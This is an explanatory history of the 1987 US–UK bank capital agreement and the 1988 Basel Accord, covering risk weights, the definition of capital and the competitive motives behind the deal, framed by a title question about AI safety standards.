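# The US–UK agreement behind the 1988 Basel Capital Accord, and whether two states could set an AI safety standard the same way

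## Bank capital and why unequal rules mattered

The Basel Capital Accord of July 1988 was the first international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mainly shareholders' money and retained profit, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the accord, capital had to come to at least 8% of a bank's assets by the end of 1992, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. Twelve industrial countries negotiated it, and virtually every country with internationally active banks later adopted it, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks in the Swiss city of Basel.)

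Talks among the twelve countries had stalled by 8 January 1987, when American bank regulators and the Bank of England announced their own proposal. Japan joined them later that year, and in December the remaining countries agreed on a common text. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) describes the two-country deal as a fait accompli that greatly sped up the wider talks.

Whether two leading states could agree on an AI safety standard between themselves and have others follow depends partly on why other countries followed the US–UK agreement in 1987. The explanation starts with what capital costs a bank and who gains when regulators let a rival hold less of it.

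### How capital absorbs losses

Brookings' *Basel III, the Banks, and the Economy* gives the example of a bank with $100 of loans. Depositors supplied $92 of the money, and the owners supplied $8 by buying shares. If borrowers fail to repay $7, the remaining loans are worth $93, which is enough to cover what the bank owes its depositors but leaves the owners with only $1 of their $8. If the owners had put in only $3 and the depositors $97, the same bad loans would have left the depositors $4 short.

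The owners' $8 is capital because the bank has not promised to pay it back. It is not a reserve of cash, since the bank has lent it out along with the depositors' money. A bank can therefore have plenty of capital and still run out of cash when many depositors want their money on the same day. This is a shortage of liquidity, which some supervisors used to worry about more than capital. Amrein records that in 1975 George Blunden, then responsible for banking supervision at the Bank of England, thought liquidity was probably the more important of the two.

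Without regulation, banks tend to hold less capital than the public would like. Owners can lose only what they invested but keep any profit left after interest, so low capital suits them better than it suits anyone else. Depositors could in principle demand higher interest from a bank with little capital, but most cannot judge the quality of its loans, and those with deposit insurance have little reason to try. A bank's failure can also harm other banks, borrowers and taxpayers. Regulators therefore set minimum capital requirements. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says the purpose is to ensure that a bank has enough capital to fail in an orderly way, with depositors protected and no loss to taxpayers.

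Regulators set a minimum for a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets. The simplest version counts all assets equally. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100 and capital of 5, but one has lent all 100 to companies while the other has lent 50 to companies and put 50 into government bonds. Both have a ratio of 5%. If the regulator gives company loans a risk weight of 100% and government bonds a risk weight of zero, the second bank's assets count as only 50 and its ratio becomes 10%.

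Regulators also have to decide what counts as capital, and a change in the definition can greatly change a bank's reported capital. British banks' reported capital jumped to 7.4% of assets in 1969, mostly because they disclosed reserves that the law had let them hide, though their ability to bear losses had changed little. In 1960 the big Swiss banks held only 84% of the capital the law required. The next year the authorities let them count some of their hidden reserves, and the figure rose to 108%. Amrein estimates that about half of the improvement came from the hidden reserves and the rest from selling new shares.

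### What a low minimum is worth to a bank

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, its shareholders want a return of 15% a year, and its debt, including deposits, costs 8% a year. With capital of 3, the bank needs 0.45 a year for its shareholders (3 × 15%) and 7.76 for its lenders (97 × 8%), or 8.21 in total. With capital of 6, it needs 0.90 for its shareholders and 7.52 for its lenders, or 8.42 in total. Each extra unit of capital replaces a unit of debt, which adds 0.07 a year to the bank's funding cost.

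A gap of 0.21 matters because a bank that lends to a large company or a foreign government has many competitors, and it might be able to charge only half a percentage point more than it pays on its own debt. At a lending rate of 8.5%, the bank with capital of 3 has 0.29 left, after satisfying its shareholders, to pay its staff and cover bad loans, while the bank with capital of 6 has 0.08. If the first bank cuts its rate to 8.21% and the second matches it, the second bank's shareholders earn 11.5% at best instead of the 15% they wanted.

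A low minimum also lets a bank grow faster. A bank with capital of 6 can hold assets of 100 if the minimum is 6%, and 200 if it is 3%. The Swiss authorities relaxed their capital rules several times from 1961 on, and Amrein estimates that the big Swiss banks would otherwise have had to be 15% to 35% smaller.

The funding example is weak because it holds the shareholders' 15% return fixed. A loss of 3 wipes out the first bank's shareholders but costs the second bank's shareholders only half their stake. The second bank's shareholders carry less risk for each unit invested, so they should accept a lower return. If they accepted 11.5%, the second bank's funding would cost 8.21, the same as the first's. Lenders who face a real risk of loss should likewise charge the safer bank less. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved a general version of this in 1958, showing that in a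 world without taxes, subsidies or bankruptcy costs, the mix of debt and equity does not affect a firm's overall funding cost.

Those conditions do not hold for banks. Lenders who expect the government to rescue a bank, or who hold insured deposits, charge it much the same interest however little capital it has, and the bank that borrows most benefits most from the guarantee. Tax also favours borrowing, since most countries let a company deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends. Raising capital from 3 to 6 removes 0.24 of deductible interest. At a tax rate of 40%, that adds about 0.10 to the bank's tax bill, nearly half of the original gap, even if shareholders behave exactly as Modigliani and Miller predict.

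The real gap is probably smaller than 0.21 but well above zero. The Bank of England takes roughly this view today. It holds that more capital raises a bank's overall funding costs at the margin, though cutting capital a long way could also raise them because investors would demand higher returns for the risk. Some of the extra cost to the bank is not a cost to society, because the treasury collects the extra tax and taxpayers save when the bank relies less on their guarantee. Bankers could therefore be right that a higher minimum hurt them against foreign rivals but wrong that it hurt their country.

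### Competitive equality is a different aim from safety

Competitive equality, often called a level playing field, means that rival banks from different countries face equally costly rules. American banks had reasons to want it. Six of the ten largest banks in the world were American in 1970 and only two in 1980, according to Amrein, and the Japanese banks that were overtaking them had much lower capital ratios. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, American bankers argued that the difference in rules directly contributed to their troubles. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), a study of how bank shareholders fared, argues that Japanese banks had a funding-cost advantage that let them capture more than a third of international lending, and that the accord's unstated purpose was to remove that advantage. Japanese banks did combine low capital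 with fast growth, but this does not show how much of the growth came from the low capital, since Japanese companies of all kinds were expanding abroad in those years.

Politicians still make the same complaint. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, reports that in 2024 President Macron called for the European Union to review how it applies the current Basel rules, arguing that the Americans had chosen not to apply them to their own banks.

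The BIS history gives both safety and competitive equality as motives for the accord. These are separate goals, and a common rule can achieve either without the other. If every country adopted a minimum capital requirement of 2%, for example, banks would compete on equal terms as far as capital rules went, but depositors would have very little protection.

A common minimum of 6% would protect depositors better but might leave competition as uneven as before. Suppose lenders trust one government to rescue its banks, and so charge them 7.8% while banks elsewhere pay 8%. If both banks raise 6 of every 100 from shareholders who want a 15% return, raising 100 costs the favoured bank 8.23 and its rival 8.42. That gap of 0.19 is nearly as large as the advantage a bank gained by halving its capital in the earlier example. Scott and Iwahara (1995) make this argument about the accord in *In Search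 of a Level Playing Field*. They conclude that it did not significantly level the field between American and Japanese banks, because the two countries still differed in their safety nets, tax and accounting rules, and approach to regulation.

A country can also raise its own minimum alone, which makes its banks safer but leaves them competing with foreign banks that hold less capital. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein later called this bind the regulator's dilemma. A regulator in that position wants foreign minimums to rise too, and may accept a weaker rule if other countries adopt it as well.

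### The regulators

In the United States, three federal agencies supervised banks: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Bank of England was the only supervisor of British banks, and it relied largely on informal persuasion until Parliament passed a banking act in 1979. In Japan the Ministry of Finance regulated the banks, and both it and the Bank of Japan, the central bank, sent people to international meetings. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), which despite its name had eleven members, met at the BIS. At the end of 1974, after bank failures in West Germany and the United States, they set up the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from their own countries and Luxembourg. *Basel banking supervisors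 and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) describes how the Committee began as a club whose members meant to learn from one another and had no plan to harmonise their rules. Peter Cooke, the Bank of England's head of banking supervision, chaired the Committee from 1977. The governors could press the Committee, but they depended on it for technical work, and some of its members answered to other bodies, such as Japan's Ministry of Finance or, from 1978, the American Comptroller. The Committee worked by consensus and had no legal power, so its standards took effect in a country only when that country's authorities wrote them into their own rules. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that this is still true of the present Basel standards.

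### How countries measured capital around 1980

These regulators started with very different rules. When the Committee's secretariat compared them at the start of 1975, continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio, according to Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*. Countries also disagreed about subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after it has paid depositors and other creditors. West Germany did not count it as capital, while Denmark let it make up as much as 40% of capital and Luxembourg as much as 50%.

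Countries also relied on capital to different degrees. *From Basel to bailouts* (2015), a history of the Basel accords, argues that most European countries had kept their banks safe since the war with a mix of other tools, including limits on who could open a bank, ceilings on deposit rates, liquidity rules and close personal supervision. If that is right, comparing capital ratios alone made some banking systems look riskier and less strictly regulated than they were.

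By 1981 Britain and the United States had both written down their methods, and had moved in opposite directions. The Bank of England weighted assets by risk but refused to set a fixed minimum, because it thought banks might expand right up to the limit. It also kept each bank's ratio confidential, fearing that publication would make capital harder to raise in a crisis. The American agencies published minimums for the first time but ignored risk, although the Federal Reserve had used a risk-weighted formula since the 1950s. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller exempted the largest banks, saying they were so complex that they needed individual assessment. Critics at the time suspected the banks were exempted because they would have failed the test. Amrein's figures support the critics. On average, American banks with assets above $5 billion held capital of less than 5% in every year from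 1972 to 1984.

The table lists the main rules as Amrein describes them. The European Economic Community (EEC), forerunner of the European Union, included West Germany, France, Italy and Britain.

| Authority | What it measured | What counted as capital | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve and Comptroller, 1981 | Capital against all assets, unweighted | Equity, retained profit and loan-loss reserves; subordinated debt in a secondary class | 5.5% for regional banks, 6.5% for small ones, none for multinationals |
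| US FDIC, 1981 | Capital against all assets, after deducting losses and half of doubtful assets | The same, without the secondary class | 5% |
| Bank of England, 1980 | Capital against assets with risk weights from 0% to 200% | Equity, reserves and subordinated debt | No fixed figure; a confidential judgement on each bank |
| Switzerland, 1981 | A separate capital charge for each of fifteen classes of asset | Equity, hidden reserves and, up to 10% of the requirement, subordinated debt | Set by ordinance for each class |
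| EEC advisory committee, after 1977 | Several ratios, one with risk weights of 0%, 20% and 100% | Two versions, with and without subordinated debt | None; for observation only |

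## Debt crisis, Congress and deadlock in Basel, 1982 to 1986

In August 1982 Mexico announced it could not meet the coming interest payments on its foreign debt. The political scientists Genschel and Plümper write in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (1997) that politicians and bankers feared other Latin American borrowers would follow, and that many international banks had very little in reserve to absorb the losses.

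American supervisors had worried about these loans for years but had made little progress. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with James V. Houpt, Jr* (2006), when examiners questioned a large bank's lending to Brazil or Argentina, the bank would bring in economists, who earned many times what an examiner did, with charts showing all the signals turning up. Houpt joined the Federal Reserve's supervision staff in 1975 but did not examine banks, and knew of this second-hand. The agencies eventually set up a joint committee to rate each country's debt, so that examiners no longer had to argue the point with each bank. Capital ratios had meanwhile fallen through most of the 1970s. Houpt credits Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, with the minimum ratios published in 1981.

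After Mexico's debt crisis, central bankers at the BIS declared that supervisors should resist any "further erosion of capital ratios". According to the BIS history, the members of the Basel Committee resolved to stop the decline and to bring their ways of measuring capital closer together, and the G10 governors backed them. Each member still faced the regulator's dilemma, because stricter capital rules would make its banks safer but could also make them less competitive with foreign banks.

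### What Congress asked for in 1983

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends money subscribed by its members to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. In 1983 Congress debated whether to increase the American subscription, or quota. Some of the new money would help Latin American governments keep paying interest to American banks, so legislators had a reason to ask the banks for something in return. They set their terms in the International Lending Supervision Act of 30 November 1983.

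The Act was strict about American banks. Its section on capital, codified as *Capital adequacy* (2000), ordered each federal agency to "cause banking institutions to achieve and maintain adequate capital" by setting minimum levels. An agency could set a separate minimum for a single bank and treat any shortfall as an unsafe practice. It could also order the bank to follow a plan for raising capital, and enforce that order like any other final order. Before 1981, according to Houpt, supervisors had relied mostly on persuasion, browbeating and their power to reject applications.

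Another provision required the agencies to make banks set aside a special reserve out of current income when borrowers in a foreign country had been unable to pay for a long time. Ordinary loan-loss reserves counted as capital under the American rules, but this special reserve did not, so a bank could no longer report profit as capital once it had moved that profit into the special reserve.

Congress asked for much less from other countries. In the Act's opening section, a declaration of policy, it told the agencies to consult foreign supervisors and seek "effective and consistent supervisory policies" on international lending. Under the capital section, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Secretary of the Treasury "shall encourage" other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen the capital of banks that lent abroad. Congress set no figure, no deadline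 and no penalty for countries that ignored the encouragement.

The Act did not apply to foreign banks as such. Each agency could extend it to foreign banks' American branches, but a branch has no shareholders of its own. Its strength depends on the parent bank, and the parent's home regulator decides how much capital the parent must hold.

Mercatus Center's *Basel Risk-Weighted Capital Standards* cites Ethan Kapstein's view that Congress had decided American banks should raise capital only as part of a multilateral effort. Congress may have hoped for that, and political economists later disagreed about whether it cared more about the banks' safety or their profits. But the law was harder on American banks than Kapstein's reading suggests, because it required the agencies to set minimums at home whether or not any foreign country did the same. If other countries could not be persuaded to follow,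 American banks would be at the disadvantage they feared.

### Volcker's 5% ratio

Volcker took the matter to the G10 governors at the BIS in March 1984. Peter Cooke, the Basel Committee's chairman, told them that his members had no consensus on capital, and Volcker reported what Congress had demanded. Amrein records that Volcker also suggested a common minimum capital requirement of 5% of all assets, without risk weights, and that the governors rejected it.

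This was roughly the rule that American agencies already applied at home. The blog post *Paul Volcker valiantly accepted that the risk weighted bank capital requirements* (2020) quotes Volcker's 2018 memoir, in which he recalled that the Europeans "firmly insisted" on a risk-based approach. They thought it common sense that some assets, such as domestic government bonds, were safer than others. Several European countries already had risk-weighted rules. Volcker was also in a weak position to insist on 5%, because the largest American banks had held less than that on average for more than a decade.

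Drach found in the archives that the governors, on Volcker's initiative, gave the Committee a new mandate to work on convergence. The Committee's secretariat also took on more people with experience of supervision. The governors allowed Cooke to make recommendations that drew on the Committee's discussions but did not have every member's support, so a reluctant country could no longer keep a proposal from reaching them, though it could still refuse to put the proposal into its own rules.

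### Why better figures made agreement harder

The Committee could not say how much capital levels differed among its members' banks until a special working group produced a common measure in 1984. By that measure, according to Genschel and Plümper, Swiss banks had capital of about 7% of assets and French banks less than 2%.

Until then, every regulator could claim that its own banks were sound, because each country counted different things as capital. West Germany and Switzerland went furthest, arguing that their own rules were adequate and that only the other countries needed to act. With comparable figures, regulators could work out what any proposed minimum would require of each country's banks. Under the 5% minimum that Volcker had wanted, a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 2 would have to raise another 3, one and a half times its existing capital, or shrink its assets to 40. A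 bank with the same assets and capital of 7 could expand its assets to 140 without raising more capital. The French authorities therefore had little reason to accept a figure near 5%, while the Swiss had no reason to want a much lower one.

The figures also made the dispute over what counts as capital more important. The Committee made its comparisons using several definitions, and one suggestion in 1985 was for a total capital ratio of 10%. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, while Swiss banks met them easily. American and British banks could meet them only by counting subordinated debt, which West Germany had long refused to treat as capital.

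A low capital ratio did not necessarily mean that a bank was close to failure. The French state owned its large banks, and depositors could expect it to rescue them if they got into trouble. Houpt remembered French banks as having assets of about 100 times their capital, but this is probably a loose recollection, since it implies a lower capital ratio than even the Committee's figures suggest. American bankers saw the state backing as an unfair advantage because it let French banks borrow cheaply with very little capital.

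Japan, France and West Germany opposed the convergence exercise, according to Drach. The Federal Reserve reported to Congress that the chances of an international standard appeared slim. In early 1986, participants at a BIS meeting openly admitted that a common requirement was unlikely. From Washington, Houpt saw the Committee work on a standard "year after year" with little apparent progress.

The Committee was more deadlocked in its bargaining over numbers than in its other work. According to the BIS history, the exercise led to a broad consensus on weighting assets by risk. *Liberté surveillée, supervision bancaire et globalisation financière au Comité de Bâle, 1974-1988* (Drach, 2016), a thesis based on central bank archives and interviews, concludes that most member countries wanted better-capitalised banks for their own reasons and were not simply giving way to American and British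 pressure. If so, the members disagreed mainly about whose banks would have to change. The United States differed from the others on method. It was pressing hardest for a common standard, but its own standard still ignored risk.

### Continental Illinois and business off the balance sheet

Continental Illinois, one of the largest banks in the United States, collapsed in May 1984, two months after Volcker's attempt in Basel. According to Genschel and Plümper, Congress responded by asking for safer regulation, while the American Bankers Association warned that it would oppose raising standards for American banks alone.

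By then the 1981 minimums were also having side effects. Because they required the same capital against every asset, a bank with limited capital earned most by holding the highest-yielding assets. Houpt recalled banks selling low-yielding federal and state securities and making more consumer and commercial loans. The New York Fed's article *The Risk-based Capital Agreement* (1988) likewise notes that low-risk, liquid assets had by some measures declined as a share of American banks' assets in the early 1980s. A bank could therefore become riskier while still meeting its minimum, much as the Europeans would have predicted of a simple ratio.

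A bank could also take on risk without adding assets. One common way was to issue a standby letter of credit, a promise to pay a customer's debt if the customer fails to. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5.5, and must hold capital of at least 5.5% of its assets. If it lends a customer another 10, it needs 0.55 more capital. If the customer instead borrows the 10 from an investor and the bank issues the investor a standby letter of credit, the bank's assets remain at 100 and it needs no more capital. In both cases the bank can lose 10 if the customer goes bankrupt.

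At the ten largest American banking organisations, standby letters of credit rose from 7.6% of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6% in the middle of 1985, even as total assets grew. Interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of interest payments, had appeared only in 1981 but by then equalled 14% of assets, and foreign exchange contracts equalled 105%. The percentages for swaps and currency contracts exaggerate the danger, because they count the whole sum on which the two sides calculate their payments. If the other side of a swap fails, the bank loses only what it costs to replace the remaining payments. A standby letter of credit is much closer to a loan, because the bank may have to pay out the full amount.

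According to the New York Fed's article, many things contributed to the growth, but the absence of any capital requirement "most likely" encouraged it. Houpt was also unsure how much of the growth came from regulation and how much from the market. Whatever the cause, the American minimums covered a shrinking share of the largest banks' activities.

### The American proposal of January 1986

In the summer of 1985 the three federal agencies began work on a risk-based measure of their own. France had introduced one in 1979 and the Bank of England in 1980, and West Germany's banking law, as amended in 1985, recognised some differences in risk. William Taylor became the Federal Reserve's director of supervision that year and, according to Houpt, was also impatient for progress on capital.

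On 15 January 1986, the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board (1986) announced their plan in a joint news release. They said they wanted to cover off-balance-sheet business and stop discouraging banks from holding safe, liquid assets. They also wanted to bring American policy closer to that of other major industrial countries and give bankers and examiners clearer guidance on how capital should relate to risk.

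The proposal sorted assets and certain off-balance-sheet items into broad risk classes and gave each class a weight. The agencies intended the weighted ratio to supplement the existing minimums. They said it would not cover every type of risk, and that examiners would still have to judge each bank's risk management and loan quality. They gave relatively little attention to the definition of capital, which had caused much trouble in Basel.

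Most of the banks and others who commented supported the idea in principle, but many objected that it would put American banks at a disadvantage at home and abroad unless foreign banks faced similar requirements. They worried most about off-balance-sheet business, which other countries' capital rules generally left out. By adopting the European approach and extending it to guarantees, the agencies would have made American rules stricter than most European ones in the business that was growing fastest.

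Commenters expected that American banks would have to charge more for letters of credit and would lose customers to foreign banks. At the funding costs used earlier, a unit of capital costs 0.07 a year more than a unit of debt, so a rule requiring 6 of capital behind guarantees of 100 would add at most 0.42 a year to their cost. But a bank earns only a fee on a guarantee, and a foreign bank not subject to the rule could undercut it by part of that 0.42.

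American banks had most reason to worry about Japanese competitors. Seven of the ten largest banks in the world were Japanese by the time of the negotiations with Japan, according to Genschel and Plümper. Amrein puts the Japanese banks' share of US assets, evidently meaning bank assets, at about one-eighth, at a time when the two governments were already in conflict over trade. The world ranking overstates how fast the Japanese banks were gaining business, because the yen rose steeply against the dollar after 1985, which made their balance sheets look larger in dollars. But their presence in the United States was still large enough that American banks faced foreign competition at home as well as in London and Hong Kong.

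Houpt recalled that American bankers supported an international effort "to bring the French and the Japanese in line", even if they did not want everything that came of it. They risked little by supporting it while the talks in Basel were stalled, since a rule that needed Japanese and French agreement might never be adopted. The Federal Reserve was less able to wait, because it had a legal duty to set adequate capital minimums and Congress wanted safer banks after Continental Illinois. But American banks were likely to fight any rule that applied only to them. The agencies spent the summer of 1986 revising their proposal, and in July the Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England about a common standard for the two countries.

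## The US–UK agreement, July 1986 to March 1987

Volcker remembered the breakthrough as coming in September 1986, over dinner in London with Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England. The blog post *September 2, 1986 was the tragic night when Paul A. Volcker* (2018) quotes his memoir, in which he recalls offering, "without a lot of forethought", to try to sell the risk-based approach to his American colleagues if agreement depended on it. In *Oral History Interview* (2008), Volcker called it a quid pro quo in which he would back the British formula and the British would work with him to raise capital standards.

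Steven Solomon's book *The Confidence Game* (1995) dates the dinner to 2 September, according to extracts in Kurowski's *If Paul Volcker leaves an explanation for why a person like he* (2018). Solomon describes a more modest start, with three senior Bank officials also at the table and Leigh-Pemberton hoping only to find enough common ground for each country to raise its own standards in parallel. The talks that followed produced a single set of rules for both countries.

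Volcker probably conceded less than he remembered. The American agencies had proposed a risk-based ratio eight months before the dinner, though only as a supplement to the simple ratio. The agreement made the risk-based ratio the main test. The Bank of England also gave up its refusal to publish a fixed minimum.

### Why these two countries could agree

The two countries' methods were already similar. Both sorted assets into broad classes of risk, and both wanted to bring off-balance-sheet business into the calculation. Both were also rewriting their rules, so neither had to abandon a settled system. According to an article on the accord in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1988), the Bank of England was already revising its rules to cover more off-balance-sheet business. It had spent about a year studying how to treat swaps and currency contracts, while the Americans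 had started only a few months before the talks.

The two regulators also had similar reasons to work together. The Federal Reserve had to act despite its banks' objections. The Bank of England had promised in a 1986 speech, *Supervision and competitive conditions*, to keep pressing for broadly common standards but to keep British banks adequately capitalised even without a comprehensive agreement. Both therefore expected to impose costs on their own banks, and each could reduce the competitive damage by getting the other to adopt a common standard.

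Supervisors in both countries thought a single framework for the two would be a major step towards a wider one, because New York and London were such important banking centres. But an agreement between the two countries could not directly set capital requirements for banks in Tokyo or Paris.

Agreement was easier because only three American agencies and one central bank had to consent, and they could settle the text without new legislation. The Spectator's *Cooke's tour* (1988) reports central bankers boasting, "rather smugly", that government ministers would never have agreed to the common standards because national pride would have got in the way.

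### Three months of private talks

In the autumn of 1986 the American agencies put their own proposal aside to work with the Bank of England. The two sides held talks in Washington and London over about three months. On 11 December the Bank's deputy governor reported on the talks to its board of directors, known as the Court. The minutes, in the Bank of England's *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1986), record that the matter "remained confidential" and that he expected a joint paper early in the New Year. They refer only to "the matters under discussion" and do not mention capital.

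At the same meeting, in a separate discussion of trade in financial services, the directors stressed that London needed to hold its position against strong competition from other centres, particularly in Japan, so safety was evidently not Britain's only motive.

The Bank of England's directors learned of the agreement itself on 8 January 1987, a few hours before the press conference, according to the Bank's *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1987). Peter Cooke, the Basel Committee's chairman, was present as one of the Bank's senior officials. He was responsible for finding a consensus among twelve countries while working for the central bank of one of the two that had just made a separate deal. The Spectator credits his diplomacy with both the US–UK agreement and the wider one that followed. The two countries had begun talks with the Japanese authorities before the end of 1986, so the secrecy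 was not complete, but most members of Cooke's Committee took no part in the talks.

### What counted as capital

The agreement, published as the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), runs to seven pages in the Bank's bulletin. It begins with primary capital, meaning resources that can absorb current losses while a bank stays in business. Ordinary shares qualify because a bank can stop paying dividends and never has to repay the money. Subordinated debt with a fixed maturity does not qualify, because the bank must pay the interest and repay the debt on time.

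The regulators therefore left ordinary subordinated debt out of primary capital, although British rules had counted it since 1980. They would still look at a second ratio, based on total capital, that gave some credit for this debt. Primary capital also excluded any gain in the market value of a bank's long-term investments, the main form of hidden reserve in Japan.

A bank could count some items without limit:

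- ordinary shares and any premium investors had paid for them
- retained profit, including the current year's
- outside shareholders' stakes in subsidiaries whose accounts the bank consolidated with its own
- general loan-loss reserves, which a bank sets aside against losses it has not yet identified.

The regulators doubted that all loan-loss reserves should count as capital. Banks sometimes labelled reserves "general" even when the money was set aside for loans that had already gone bad, and so was not available for any other loss. Because the regulators could not always identify these reserves, they counted all general reserves as capital for the time being and asked for comments on phasing them out.

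Two weaker kinds of capital counted only up to a limit. The first was preferred shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do. They had to have either no maturity date or an original maturity of at least 25 years. The second was perpetual subordinated debt, which the bank never had to repay, provided that the debt could absorb losses and the bank could defer interest when it made no profit. Together, the two could count for no more than half of what remained of the unlimited items after subtracting intangible assets such as goodwill. In the paper's example, a bank with $100 million of unlimited items and $10 million of intangible assets can count at most $45 million of preferred shares and perpetual debt, which is half of the remaining $90 million.

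The New York Fed's article gives a higher limit. It says weaker capital could equal the whole amount of the stronger "base" capital, which would allow the same bank about twice as much. The January paper is the better authority because it is the agreement itself, and it states the 50% limit in the text, the worked example and the tables. The article appeared a year later, after the Basel Committee had adopted a two-tier definition with the more generous limit, and it probably applies that limit to the earlier deal by mistake.

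After adding up its capital, a bank had to deduct its intangible assets, because they may be worth nothing when a bank is in trouble. In the example, a bank using the full allowance would have $145 million of primary capital and, after deducting $10 million of intangibles, $135 million to set against its risks. Banks also had to deduct investments in subsidiaries and associated companies outside the consolidated accounts. In Britain, they had to deduct holdings of other banks' capital as well. If two banks buy equal amounts of each other's new shares, both report more capital, but together they can bear no more losses than before.

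Even in this part of the text, the two countries' rules differed in places. American regulators let banks keep counting toward capital the intangible assets that existing US rules allowed, while the Bank of England deducted all intangible assets. American regulators would decide case by case whether to deduct holdings of other banks' capital. American banks could keep counting certain existing convertible securities, and British banks past increases in the value of their premises. A few British banks could also count undisclosed past profits until Britain phased out the practice.

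### Five weights

The regulators then sorted assets into five classes, mostly according to who owed the money. The Bank of England gave up its old weights of 150% and 200%, which had applied to property, shares in unlisted companies and loans to connected parties. The table shows the main entries. Unless marked otherwise, claims on a government or central bank are claims on those of the lending bank's own country.

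| Weight | Both countries | Britain only | United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; claims on the central bank | Export and shipbuilding loans with a government guarantee | |
| 10% | Government debt with a year or less to run | Short-term loans to discount houses and certain other specialist dealers in the London money and bond markets | |
| 25% | Longer government debt; most loans with a government guarantee; loans to banks with a year or less to run | Local authorities; public corporations | Shares in the Federal Reserve Banks |
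| 50% | International development banks of which the country is a member | | Agencies the government sponsors but does not guarantee; general debt of states and cities |
| 100% | Companies and individuals; loans to banks with more than a year to run; most debt of foreign governments | Net open position in foreign currency | State and city bonds repaid from a particular project's revenue |

The national exceptions mostly favoured borrowers with political or institutional ties to their own government. A British bank lending 100 to a city council would add 25 to its weighted assets, while an American bank lending 100 to a city would add 50. Government-guaranteed export loans had a weight of zero in Britain, and comparable American loans had a weight of 25%. These differences were small compared with the gap between a risk-weighted system and an unweighted one, but they let each side keep arrangements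 it did not want to change.

The weights were crude in other ways. A loan to a bank counted for 25% if it had a year to run and 100% if it had thirteen months, a cutoff the regulators admitted was arbitrary. Loans to all companies carried the same weight, and Volcker recalled banks asking why they had to hold as much capital against General Motors as against "some slipshod company".

Debt of all foreign governments also carried a single weight, except for local-currency debt that a bank had funded with local deposits. A dollar loan to Brazil therefore required the same capital as one to West Germany. Fear of losses in Latin America was a major reason the American campaign for more capital began, but the regulators left bank examiners to assess differences in risk between countries. The weights treated the government debt of other Basel Committee members much less favourably than American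 or British government debt, which gave those members a reason to want a say in the rules.

### The dispute over government bonds

Neither country's regulators expected their own government to default, but the January text still gave its debt a weight of 10% or 25%, depending on whether the debt had more than a year to run. Solomon's account suggests that the weight was zero, and Volcker remembered "little or no capital" against government securities.

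The regulators meant these weights to cover interest rate risk. When interest rates rise, a bond paying the old, lower rate loses market value, and the loss is larger the longer the bond has left to run. The regulators had no direct way to measure this risk across a whole bank, so they used the maturity of its government bonds as a stand-in.

Two of the three American agencies, the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, recorded their disagreement in a footnote. They argued that a bank's interest rate risk depends on how its assets compare with its debts, not on whether it holds a particular bond. A bank that buys a ten-year bond with money borrowed for ten years at a fixed rate is largely protected. The proposal would not have required extra capital for interest rate risk from a bank that used overnight deposits to make ten-year fixed-rate loans to companies, even though that bank would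 be badly exposed. The two agencies wanted to put all Treasury debt in the 10% class and have examiners assess interest rate risk bank by bank. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England accepted the reasoning but kept the split as a temporary measure.

The agencies had the better argument, and the other side more or less admitted it. The agreement came out with the dispute unresolved, which suggests that the two central banks put a high value on speed.

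### Guarantees and credit lines

For off-balance-sheet business, a bank first multiplied the contract amount by a conversion factor to estimate the size of the equivalent loan, then applied the customer's risk weight. Financial guarantees and standby letters of credit had a factor of 100%, so a bank that guaranteed a company's debt of 10 added 10 to its weighted assets, as if it had made the loan. This closed the loophole in the American minimums of 1981.

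Trade-related contracts had a factor of 50%, because they were often short-term and customers had strong business reasons to honour them. A $10 million commercial letter of credit, which promises payment to an exporter, counted as $5 million. If the customer was a company, all $5 million went into weighted assets.

The factor for a promise to lend depended on how long the bank was bound. An undrawn credit line of 100 counted as 10 if the bank could cancel it within a year, 25 if it had to wait up to five years, and 50 if it had to wait longer. The regulators worried most about long contracts that committed a bank to lend if others would not, because customers would use these contracts when credit was scarce. But a bank could cut the amount counted from 50 to 10 by reserving the right to cancel every year, even if it rarely expected to use that right.

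### Two banks under the new measure

Suppose Bank A has capital of 5 and the following business:

| Business | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term government paper | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Loans to companies | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Financial guarantees for companies | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | | | 67 |

Its weighted ratio is 5 divided by 67, or 7.5%. The old American measure left out the guarantees and counted the other assets in full, so it would have given 5 divided by 90, or 5.6%.

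Bank B also has capital of 5 and guarantees of 10, but all of its 90 in assets are loans to companies. Its unweighted ratio is the same 5.6%, but its weighted assets are 100, so its weighted ratio is only 5%. Unlike the old measure, the new one showed that Bank B had much less capital for the credit risk it was taking.

Bank A's ratio also depended on the maturity of its assets. If its government paper had more than a year to run, its weighted assets would rise from 67 to 70 and its ratio would fall to 7.1%. The outcome of the dispute between the American agencies would therefore change this bank's ratio by about a third of a percentage point. If its loans to other banks had more than a year to run instead, its weighted assets would be 82 and its ratio 6.1%.

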